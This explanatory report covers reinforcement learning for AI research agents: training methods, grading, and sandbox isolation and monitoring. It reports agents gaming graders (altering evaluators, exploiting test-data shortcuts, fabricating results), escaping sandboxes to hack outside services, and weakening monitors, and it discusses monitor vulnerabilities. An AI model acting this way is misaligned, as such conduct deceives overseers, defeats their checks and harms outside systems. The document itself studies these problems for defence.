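Suppose the starting program has an accuracy of 70% and the best human result is 90%. An edit that raises accuracy from 75% to 80% earns 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. The trainer only has to wait for one action, which involves at most one experiment.

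Liu and colleagues compared step-by-step training with training on whole attempts, starting from the same imitation-trained model and making 39 updates with each method. On ten new tasks, step-by-step training improved on the starting programs by an average of 15.9%, compared with 2.9% for training on whole attempts. It also took much less GPU time, although they don't give a single speed-up figure.

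Two of the ten tasks account for 79% of the 15.9% average improvement, and the median was only about 1.8%. The average improvement on new tasks rose with the number of training tasks, from about 3% with three tasks to about 6% with six and 16% with nine.

Single-step training limits the agent to practising in situations that GPT-4o-mini reached. Liu and colleagues argue that the situations an agent reaches change little once it can use the environment properly. That is plausible for a small model and a short task, but less so for an agent that has become much better than the one that produced the examples.

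*AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding the agent's own results to the collection. If the agent's program crashes, the program and its error message become a debugging task, and if it works, improving it becomes a new task. At each update, the system selects eight of these starting points and has the agent write eight programs from each.

Many starting points are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the system gives each one a priority based on its latest results:

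priority = standard deviation of the rewards × (1 − mean reward)

The chance of selecting a starting point rises exponentially with its priority. The last column below uses the setting that applies once the collection is full.

| Rewards of eight programs | Priority | Chance of selection, relative to a priority of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Four at 0.2 and four at 0.6 | 0.12 | 3 |
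| Seven at 0 and one at 0.8 | 0.24 | 11 |

The system also lowers the chance of repeating recent choices. One lucky success can still give a starting point high priority until the system next selects it.

Cai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 134 *MLE-Dojo* competitions, after removing those that overlap with MLE-bench. Training took two days, with 16 GPUs for the model and 80 for running its programs. They report 400 updates, though one table lists 520. With 400, the model was updated about every seven minutes. If each update had waited for a 12-hour attempt, the time limit in their tests, training would have taken 200 days. The system also ran rollouts and updates asynchronously, but they did not measure how much time that saved.

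Across three attempts at each of 22 competitions, the full method raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 27% to 52%, or from 18 to 34 medals. Ordinary GRPO with the same number of updates reached 35%. The method reached 45% without the growing collection of starting points and 43% without the priorities. The full method's medal rate had a standard deviation of nearly nine percentage points across the three repetitions, so the contribution of each part is uncertain.

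Most of the improvement came early in each attempt. After training, the agent needed an average of 3.7 steps to produce a valid submission, down from 18.5. Going by the reported percentages, first valid submissions won 18 medals after training and 6 before. Those account for 12 of the 16 extra medals, and the other 4 came from larger gains later in the attempt. Single-step training therefore mainly taught the agent to write a better first program, though it also helped somewhat with long attempts.

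### Using fewer or shorter rollouts

Better task selection can also reduce the number of updates. *EnvSched* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for 2,550 tasks in 51 simulated environments, where agents use software tools to do things like change a reservation. The scheduler uses past results from similar tasks to predict which tasks will produce a wide range of scores. It gives half of each batch to those tasks and the other half to environments and tasks the agent has seen less often.

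With this scheduler, an 8-billion-parameter model reached an average score of 48.8 after 40 updates, a score it did not reach in 120 updates with random selection. If the same reduction applied to eight-hour research rollouts, 40 days of training would become about 13. But these were tool-use tasks, and it may be harder to predict which research tasks will be useful when each has had only a few attempts.

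Another way to save time is to start with short rollouts and lengthen them as the agent improves. For example, 100 updates with one-hour rollouts, 50 with four-hour rollouts and 50 with eight-hour rollouts would take 700 hours, or 29 days instead of 67.

*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit on turns in stages, from 25 to 75, for an agent that searches the web and examines images. Validation scores improved as the limit rose. In a separate run with a limit of 75 from the start, scores were at first about the same as with 25 turns, then got worse. That run also kept using guidance from a stronger model, which the main run dropped early, so the longer limit may not have been the only cause.

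Training with short time limits can teach the agent habits that are hard to undo. If four-hour experiments always fail under a one-hour limit, the agent may rarely propose them by the time the limit rises. Tai and colleagues saw a related problem when their agent began repeating a narrow set of strategies while its reward was still improving. They returned to an earlier checkpoint and resumed training with a lower learning rate and a stronger incentive for the agent to vary its choices.

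### One score for hundreds of actions

Long rollouts would be difficult to learn from even if they took no time. An agent may take hundreds of actions before it gets a score, and GRPO gives all of those actions the same advantage.

If each of 300 actions independently changes the final score by a random amount with standard deviation s, the final score has a standard deviation of s × √300. Comparing two options for one action with the same precision therefore takes 300 times as many rollouts as it would if that action had its own score.

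Single-step rewards solve this by scoring each action separately, but they undervalue actions whose benefits come later. In *ML-Agent*, reading a file earns 0 even if it reveals a bug that has been harming every experiment. In *Athanor*, an agent improved its model after noticing that the model often repeated itself. A reward for immediate improvement would have credited only the later fix, not the observation that led to it.

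Tai and colleagues used a stronger model to provide more detailed feedback during the first few updates. The agent still chose its own actions, but each word also received a signal based on

(1 − rollout reward) × (log probability under the stronger model − log probability under the agent)

The signal encourages words to which the stronger model assigns a higher probability than the agent does, and it has the most effect when the rollout went badly. It gives different actions different feedback and requires no additional experiments. However, it measures agreement with the stronger model, not whether an action helped, and a laboratory training its best model may not have a stronger one.

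Long rollouts can also exceed the agent's context window. Tai and colleagues trained with a context of about 128,000 tokens and a limit of 75 turns, which allows roughly 1,700 tokens per turn. At that rate, 300 turns would need over 500,000 tokens. If the system deletes or summarises earlier text to make room, the agent may lose the record of why an experiment failed and repeat it. The trainer also has to save the shortened history the agent had at each step. Otherwise it would calculate the probability of an action using information the agent no longer had.

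Keeping the whole history doesn't guarantee progress either. In one run of an existing multi-agent system that Zhang and colleagues examined, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the agents kept running until they had used a billion. They repeatedly concluded that their solutions were optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools.

Zhang and colleagues built a system that stores programs and results outside the agents' conversations. One agent, the Advisor, reads a summary of the evidence and assigns experiments. Each worker agent starts with a fresh context containing only its assignment, its current program and recent feedback. On a task to speed up a program for a simulated processor, the system matched the best competing system's final result using 93% fewer tokens.

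Zhang and colleagues did not train the agents, but the same design could make training easier. Each worker's session could serve as a short rollout from a stored starting point, like those in AceGRPO. Training the Advisor would be harder, because the value of its assignments might become clear only after many more experiments.

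## Grading open-ended research results

All of these training methods need a score for the finished work. A script can score the work in a minute if the agent's job is to lower a loss, but an expert can take days to judge the answer to a research question. For tasks between these extremes, builders can scale a metric against a known solution or have a model apply a rubric, which is a list of separately scored criteria.

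### Held-out metrics

The simplest grader scores the agent's model or predictions on data the agent never sees. A one-minute evaluation on one GPU costs about six cents at the $3.49 per GPU-hour used earlier, and even the full evaluations in *Athanor* cost only about $10 each.

How well it works depends on how the builder divides the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents small prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on a hidden one. In one task, the rows of a table came from entities such as users or devices, and the number to predict was

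target = signal from the features + offset for that entity + noise

In one task, the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up an entity's past values instead of making a prediction. The hidden test set contained only new entities, for which the lookup was useless. In another task, the training data contained near-copies of the public test rows. In a third, the labels were coin flips, so an agent could reliably beat 50% only by fitting the public labels.

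Two model judges read the records of 1,258 runs and classed an average of 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated entities and 16.3% on the one with random labels. Some of these cases are debatable, because the agents were told to maximise the public score, and using an identifier that comes with the data isn't obviously cheating. But an explicit warning against such shortcuts only lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. For six of the seven agents, the records also showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges flagged.

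If the training reward comes from the hidden test set, the lookup earns no extra reward, so training doesn't encourage it. But if the builder splits the original rows at random, the same entities will appear on both sides, and the lookup will work on the hidden set too. The builder has to know how the data arose and split it by entity, or by date if the model will have to predict the future.

### Scores scaled against a reference solution

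Suppose one agent lowers a loss by 0.1 and another raises accuracy by ten points. RE-Bench puts such results on a common scale. It consists of seven machine learning research environments from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. The supplied starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. The straight line through those two points is

scaled score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

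The formula also works when lower is better, because both differences change sign. Suppose the task is to speed up a script that takes 240 seconds, and the reference solution takes 60. An agent that reaches 120 seconds scores (120 − 240) ÷ (60 − 240), or 0.67. One that reaches 30 seconds, twice as fast as the reference, scores only 1.17. If the builder takes the logarithm of each time first, these scores become 0.5 and 1.5, so each halving of the time adds 0.5.

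METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts to measure what a skilled person could do in a working day, which neither end of the scale shows. The attempts took 568 hours of expert work, or about 81 hours per environment. This work only has to be done once, and grading an agent afterwards only requires running the metric.

The choice of starting point can make a scaled score misleading. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, compared small language models that agents had improved with the developers' own post-trained versions, which serve as the reference here. Applying RE-Bench's formula to the results of their best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the last column:

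| Benchmark | Starting models | Agent's models | Reference models | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 0.89 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 0.61 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 0.31 |
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 0.12 |

An agent could score about 0.60 on science, nearly the 0.61 achieved, just by teaching a model to guess in the required format. Random guessing would get about 25% of those questions right, but the starting models scored lower because they often failed to answer in that format.

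Across all seven benchmarks in the study, the agent's average scaled score was 0.36. The starting models would have scored 0.24 without any training if they had been shown a few examples in the prompt. A builder can avoid rewarding such easy gains by applying the obvious fixes before measuring the baseline.

Rescaling a task's scores linearly doesn't change GRPO's advantages, though taking logarithms of the scores does. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so without rescaling, a task measured in points of accuracy would have far more influence on the model than one measured in hundredths of a unit of loss.

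The RE-Bench environments have become too easy to separate the best agents. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page converts METR's logged scores into passes and failures. OpenAI's o3 passed in 19% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. The logs come from the task set METR uses to estimate how long a task agents can complete, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes as nearly saturated. At a 97% pass rate, all eight runs would pass in 78% of groups of eight, and those groups would teach the agent nothing. The scaled score may remain useful for longer, because an agent can score above 1 by beating the reference solution.

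### Rubrics that a model applies

Many research results can't be reduced to one number. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) grades attempts to replicate whole machine learning papers without the original code. For each of 20 papers, the team worked with one of its authors to write a rubric that breaks the replication into a tree of requirements. The top requirement is general, such as that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. They kept dividing the requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes. Each rubric took several weeks, and together they contain 8,316 of these items, an average of 416 per paper.

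Each item at the bottom of the tree is graded pass or fail on whether the code is correct, whether it ran, or whether the result matches the paper. The score of each higher item is the weighted average of the items below it. For example, if a contribution gives a weight of 1 to the code, 1 to running it and 2 to matching the result, an agent that writes correct code that runs but doesn't match the paper's result would score 50%. Like the milestone rewards in SandMLE, this lets the grader tell a near miss from a complete failure.

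The agent doesn't see the rubric. Once it finishes, the researchers rerun its work on a fresh machine, so the agent can't pass by typing the expected numbers into a results file. The standard is hard even for people to meet. On three of the papers, people who had a machine learning PhD or were working towards one averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper.

Experts needed tens of hours to grade one submission, so Starace and colleagues built a judge from a language model. For each rubric item, the model reads the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files in the submission, then marks the item as passed or failed. To test the judge, they compared its grades with their own manual grades for five replication attempts. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83, while random answers scored 0.49. F1 is a measure of accuracy that takes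 into account both wrongly passed and wrongly failed items. The larger o1 model reached 0.84 but cost $830 per submission, versus $66 for o3-mini.

An error rate of 17% per item sounds high, but errors partly cancel over hundreds of items. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 17% of the bad items and wrongly fails 17% of the good ones. The expected score is then

judged score = 0.17 + 0.66 × true score

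The judge would give submissions that deserve 20% and 40% about 30% and 43%. If its errors were independent and the 416 items had equal weights, the standard deviation of each score would be 1.8 points, so the judge would nearly always rank the two submissions correctly. In practice, a judge may make the same mistake on many related items. If it gives undeserved credit for confident comments in the code, for instance, training will teach the agent to write such comments.

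Cost is a more immediate problem. Grading one rollout costs $66, so grading eight costs $528, more than twice the $223 of GPU time they use if each runs for eight hours on one GPU. Starace and colleagues report early results from a version of the grader that costs about a tenth as much. They also tried grading only the code, without running it, which reduced the cost to about $10 per submission. But o1's code-only scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full test, so an agent trained on code-only scores could learn to write plausible code that gives the wrong results.

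### Training on rubric scores

Several projects already use rubric scores as training rewards. They train agents that search for information and write long reports, not agents that run experiments. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a model judge mark each criterion from 0 to 4, convert the mark to a fraction and calculate

rubric reward = sum of (weight × fraction) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose a report gets 4, 2 and 0 on criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Its reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6, or 0.67. The full reward also includes smaller amounts for correct formatting, good citations and use of the search tools.

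*DR Tulu* (2025) uses a similar weighted score, with marks of 0, 0.5 or 1, and argues that specific criteria leave less room for a judge's biases than a general verdict does. *RubricEM* (2026) describes an agent that gets separate feedback on different stages of its work, which helps avoid giving hundreds of actions the same credit. The agent averaged 55.5 on four long-form research tests, the highest of the open models compared.

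Good rubrics may also reduce the number of tasks a developer needs. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples beat others trained on 16,000 to 90,000. But its system researches each question before writing the rubric, so each example takes more work to prepare.

These results show that agents can learn from rubrics, but experimental research is harder to grade than a report. A judge can check a report against its sources. To check a claim about an experiment, the judge must also verify that the code did what the paper describes and that the numbers came from an actual run.

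Lee, Kim and colleagues built these checks into the rubrics for *Into the Unknown* (2026). Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own computational papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. They also set conditions for success. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts and the task descriptions. Nine agents received all the conditions in advance and wrote 15 papers each. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, code and logs.

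None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity checks. The most common reasons were claims of work that the agent never did, differences between the paper and the code, and numbers that contradicted the logs. A single failed check was enough to fail a whole submission. GPT-6 Astra had the best record, passing the integrity checks on 11 of its 15 papers, though it may have benefited from also being the judge.

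Judging a submission took about 28 minutes, compared with more than 14 hours to produce one, so it would add little to the length of a rollout. But if the reward required a submission to meet every condition, all 135 submissions would score zero. Rewarding the share of conditions met would provide a more informative training signal, though an agent could then earn a good score for a paper with one fabricated result. Giving no reward to papers that fail an integrity check could prevent this, but with current agents it would again leave many groups with only zero rewards.

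Model judges also differ in how strict they are. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two models review the same five agent-written papers. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. A judge that is equally harsh on every paper does no harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes the difference. Mixing judges within a group would be a mistake, because a paper could then get a negative advantage just because the stricter judge scored it. Disagreement about which papers are better is more serious. The gap between these two judges varied by paper. It averaged 1.3 points, but on one paper their scores were 6 and 4.

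### Review by experts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs. An author of each original paper, who was well placed to judge the work, then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

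The agent did all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. It also reviewed the literature and produced two complete papers, but the reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both papers would have passed most of the checks that an automatic grader could easily make. The code ran, a single script reproduced the results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Both papers would have earned many points on a rubric with items for working code, repeated runs and honest reporting. They did exceed the nine-page limit, a fault that a script could have caught.

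The serious faults were in the reasoning. In the work on shifted data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Every number in the paper could be correct without supporting that conclusion. In the personas paper, the agent had apparently picked its main traits by hand, and its measure of them may have been circular. A rubric's author would have to anticipate such faults to catch them, which is hard because an experiment can be badly designed in many ways.

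Model reviewers noticed many of these problems. The agent could send its drafts to a second agent for review, and over 15 rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts firmly rejected. An external reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent gave that recommendation too much weight.

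Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable model reviewer could make reinforcement learning on research much more effective. Their study can't show whether one exists, because both papers in the study were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate and would have been useless for training.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults. Lee and colleagues included newer models, and their results suggest that the problem persists, although they relied on a model judge.

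Expert review is also far too slow to provide rewards. Kirgis and colleagues report that a review takes days. At two days each, one group of eight rollouts would need 16 days of an expert's time, and one pass over 1,000 tasks would need about 64 working years. Ordinary conference reviews are quicker but noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, one would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Experts are more useful for checking an automatic grader on a small sample that includes both good and bad papers.

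### Cheating on research tasks

Research tasks offer some unusual ways to raise the score without doing the research:

| Form of cheating | Defence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test data | Keep the final test set away from the agent | Public benchmarks may be available online |
| Selecting a lucky seed | Retrain the submitted method with new seeds | Each seed needs another training run |
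| Altering the evaluator | Run a protected copy outside the agent's workspace | Doesn't prevent shortcuts in the data |
| Submitting someone else's model | Rebuild the model from the submitted code | Needs another training run |

Agents seem especially prone to reward hacking on research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broader set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench's research tasks, or at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the agent could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. Human experts had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

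Protecting the evaluator works well against the most direct attacks. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), agents tried to alter the evaluator in half of their attempts at three tasks. Half of all attempts ended with a compromised score when agents could change the evaluator, and none did when the system locked it. Kampa and colleagues use the same defence in the Shakespeare task.

A lucky seed is harder to spot because the agent may break no rule. If an agent trains the same model with 20 seeds and submits the best, its score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average by chance alone, or 0.9 points with the standard deviation of 0.5 points used earlier. Retraining with one new seed removes this bias, but the score is still noisy. Retraining also adds $28 to the cost of grading if the method takes eight GPU-hours to train.

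Rank and colleagues found that some agents trained on test data or submitted a model that someone else had already post-trained. They use a language model as a judge to detect both, and any run it flags gets the starting model's score. This penalty might not be enough to discourage cheating if the scores are used for training. On a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the official post-trained model scores 1, the best agent scored 0.36 without cheating. Submitting the official model would score higher on average unless the judge caught it at least 64% of the time.

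A negative score for cheating would lower that threshold, but METR warns that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach the agent to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It recommends using the monitor to find weaknesses in the grader and then fixing them. This takes more work, because someone has to understand each exploit and perhaps discard the rollouts that used it.

Telling the agent not to cheat is easier but unreliable. METR found that such instructions made almost no difference to o3 on one task, and Prasad and colleagues measured a drop of only six points. In a one-week student project that BlueDot published, a threat of disqualification reduced o3's cheating from ten of ten runs to three of ten. That is too few runs to rely on, and an agent in training would soon learn whether anyone carried out the threat.

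### Research whose value appears later

Some research proves valuable only when other people build on it, which can take months or years. Citations, the usual measure, are of little use before then. When Lee and colleagues chose papers for their tasks, the older ones had 32 to 428 citations, while those from 2026 had zero to six. They relied on the scientists' judgement for the newer papers.

This evidence arrives too slowly for reinforcement learning. If training took 200 updates and the scores for each took six months to arrive, it would last a century. Collecting the scores in parallel would be faster, but they would apply to choices made by a version of the agent that the developers had long since replaced.

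A builder can sometimes get part of the evidence early. If a method's value depends on whether it works at larger scale, a larger run can test that now, though it is expensive. A builder could also train a model to predict which papers will matter, using old papers whose influence is already known. But the model may have memorized which of them became famous, and an agent rewarded on the model's predictions might learn to imitate the topics and style of influential papers.

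Delayed evidence would be more useful for checking the graders. A laboratory could record which of its agents' results staff were still using six months later, see which rubric items had predicted this, and give those items more weight in the next round of training. The sample would be biased because staff are unlikely to try ideas that the current grader scored badly, so the laboratory would also need to follow up on some of those ideas.

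The personas paper shows how an early score might miss a useful result. The agent found that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make the model misbehave more broadly. Kirgis and colleagues describe this finding as potentially interesting. If later work builds on it, it could prove more useful than the paper's score of 2 out of 6 suggests, but a training update would have needed the score long before anyone knew.

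## Isolating research agents from outside systems

An agent can cause harm while pursuing a high score, even if the grader is sound. This is hard to prevent in research tasks because research normally depends on outside resources. To build on a paper, a person downloads packages, a dataset and perhaps a published model's weights. An agent that works the same way needs access to outside systems, which it may use for things the task doesn't require.

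Each outside resource a research agent uses adds its own risk. A package comes from an outside server and may run code when the agent installs it. An agent searching for a dataset can find the task's published solution. GPU jobs often run on a shared service outside the agent's sandbox, as in *Athanor*, so a flaw in that service could expose other work. Long rollouts also give the agent more time to find such weaknesses.

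OpenAI describes a long-running model that was more persistent than its predecessors. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox limit, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. One example came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Persistence is useful in a research agent, so a builder can't simply train it away. Models in training may also be less safe than released ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that they may not have finished their safety training.

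The number of people involved makes isolation harder still. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer as saying that training needs many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments.

### Moving the resources inside

Builders usually replace package downloads with a local mirror, a copy of the packages on the laboratory's own machines. They have to guess which packages an agent might want. If the mirror holds only what the baseline uses, the agent can't practise choosing a better library.

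An incomplete mirror can also make an agent more likely to misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when they can't complete it as intended, so Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable. The builder of a training task should solve it again after cutting off the network, since a missing package could make an otherwise solvable task impossible.

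Datasets and model weights are simpler to copy in advance. Ten models the size of the one in *Athanor* would take 80 gigabytes, and many tasks could share one read-only copy. The bigger problem is that the selection can give away the answer, which makes the task less realistic. In ResearchGym's materials science task, the published solution involved collecting thousands of documents. An offline agent could try this only if the builder had stored the documents, and the builder would have to add plenty of irrelevant material because a folder containing only those documents would be a strong hint.

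OpenAI has done this on a large scale. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), its agents still get browsers and coding tools but work in an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages. A saved web helps with training because every rollout in a group sees the same pages, and the builder can delete a published solution once instead of blocking each address where it might appear. But the agent can't find pages that nobody saved, and the collection becomes outdated unless someone refreshes it.

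If a task needs a connection, the builder can limit it to an approved list of addresses. Voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 recommends such a list, along with a monitored gateway and, where possible, single-use infrastructure. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance also recommends watching for channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run models unmonitored. Saving weights and running models are part of machine learning research, so a simple ban would make most tasks impossible. The controls have to distinguish the small models a task is about from the agent's own model.

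### Watching what the agent does

Staff can use logs to reconstruct what happened, but monitoring is meant to stop harm as it occurs. OpenAI's system first runs detectors on the model's internal activity at every token. The detectors pass possible problems to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though the figure varies considerably between workloads.

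This is a small part of the cost of a long research task. In the *Athanor* campaign, it would have added about $215, or less than 2% of the total. For a bug fix, where generating text accounts for most of the running cost, the increase would be much closer to 20%.

False alarms could cause more trouble. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops a rollout once in every 1,000 hours of agent work. A batch of 64 eight-hour rollouts contains 512 hours, so the chance of at least one wrongful stop is

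1 − e^(−512/1,000) ≈ 40%

On-policy training would then have to wait for a replacement or continue without that rollout.

Staff can also respond to alerts too slowly. In August, OpenAI's rule was that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. In September, a research model gained limited internet access. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received an alert within twelve minutes of the first outside response and that a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the run continued for almost two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An unattended eight-hour rollout needs a monitor that can pause it automatically.

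The monitor also has to be out of the agent's reach. Clubic reports that two OpenAI agents weakened monitoring during internal coding tasks in early October, after interpreting ordinary instructions as permission to do so. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to avoid giving the agent an incentive to evade it.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, isolation began to delay training directly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

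OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It announced this on August 18, when its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown both to the July incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. It said the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on August 28, after the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

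The September incident led to a second, broader pause, which lasted 11 days. It covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

The earlier example of 200 on-policy updates, each waiting for eight-hour rollouts, would take 67 days without interruption. The two-week pause would take as long as 42 updates and the 11-day pause as long as 33, so a run caught by both would take 92 days. A laboratory can use the GPUs for other work during a pause, so the delay does not necessarily waste compute.

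Anthropic's main disruption began before the July incidents. In early April, it started a company-wide security effort because its models had become more attractive to attackers and its own use of agents had grown. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent an average of two to three months on this, the total was 25 to 38 engineer-years. Only part of that went to training environments, since the work also protected model weights, customer data and other internal systems.

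After finding in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside evaluations, Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed with a new monitor in those environments. Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an updated monitor.

### What has resumed since October

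OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company first tested its defences, fixed the weaknesses it found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Teams of agents had tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and reserves compute to continue these tests. It did not resume training the model involved in the September incident, according to Clubic. Anthropic cut internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, about two weeks before OpenAI explained its new policy.

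Most of the evidence that the new controls work comes from OpenAI. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several more vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

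The restrictions have remained in place since the pauses ended. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described training without live internet access as the responsible approach. Models must also pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to public release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that disconnecting data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to work inside them. OpenAI found a less drastic arrangement, in which researchers still control experiments remotely but the models can reach only the offline world. According to InfoCom, Adler also doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company acting alone. That objection still applies because the American guidance is voluntary. The British government's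 AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to impose requirements either.

### Safety cases before a run continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using it for decisions about developing AI systems as well as releasing them. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new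 capabilities make AI systems harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

Several of the proposed guidelines would add work to the preparation of an environment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists them:

- Agents and people review the training data, and builders adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment.
- Attack tests cover the sandbox, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could touch, including a web cache.
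- Transcripts go into storage that nobody can later alter.
- A live monitor alerts staff and automatically pauses a run when it detects a serious problem.

IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) adds operational measures such as approvals, audits, the ability to roll back a run and a written account of the remaining risk.

Much of this would be easy for the Shakespeare task because the agent needs no network. The builder would mainly have to test the sandbox and the control program. If a task also used a web cache, a package mirror and a shared GPU queue, the builder would have to test those too, but could reuse the results for other tasks.

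OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the agent's step-by-step reasoning, because rewarding or punishing it could teach the agent to hide its thoughts from monitors. A grader could still read the code, the experiment logs and the final paper. But if a builder planted a fault in the data to see whether the agent noticed, the grader could give credit only if the agent mentioned the fault or acted on it in that work.

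### One-off and recurring costs

| When the cost arises | Work |
|---|---|
| Once, followed by maintenance | Sandboxes, network controls, mirrors, saved web pages, log storage and monitoring software |
| For each new task | Adding packages and data, solving the task offline, checking the grader and stating what the agent may access |
| For each rollout | Monitoring, storing logs and handling alarms |
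| For each new run or stronger model | Repeating attack tests, updating the safety documentation and obtaining approval |

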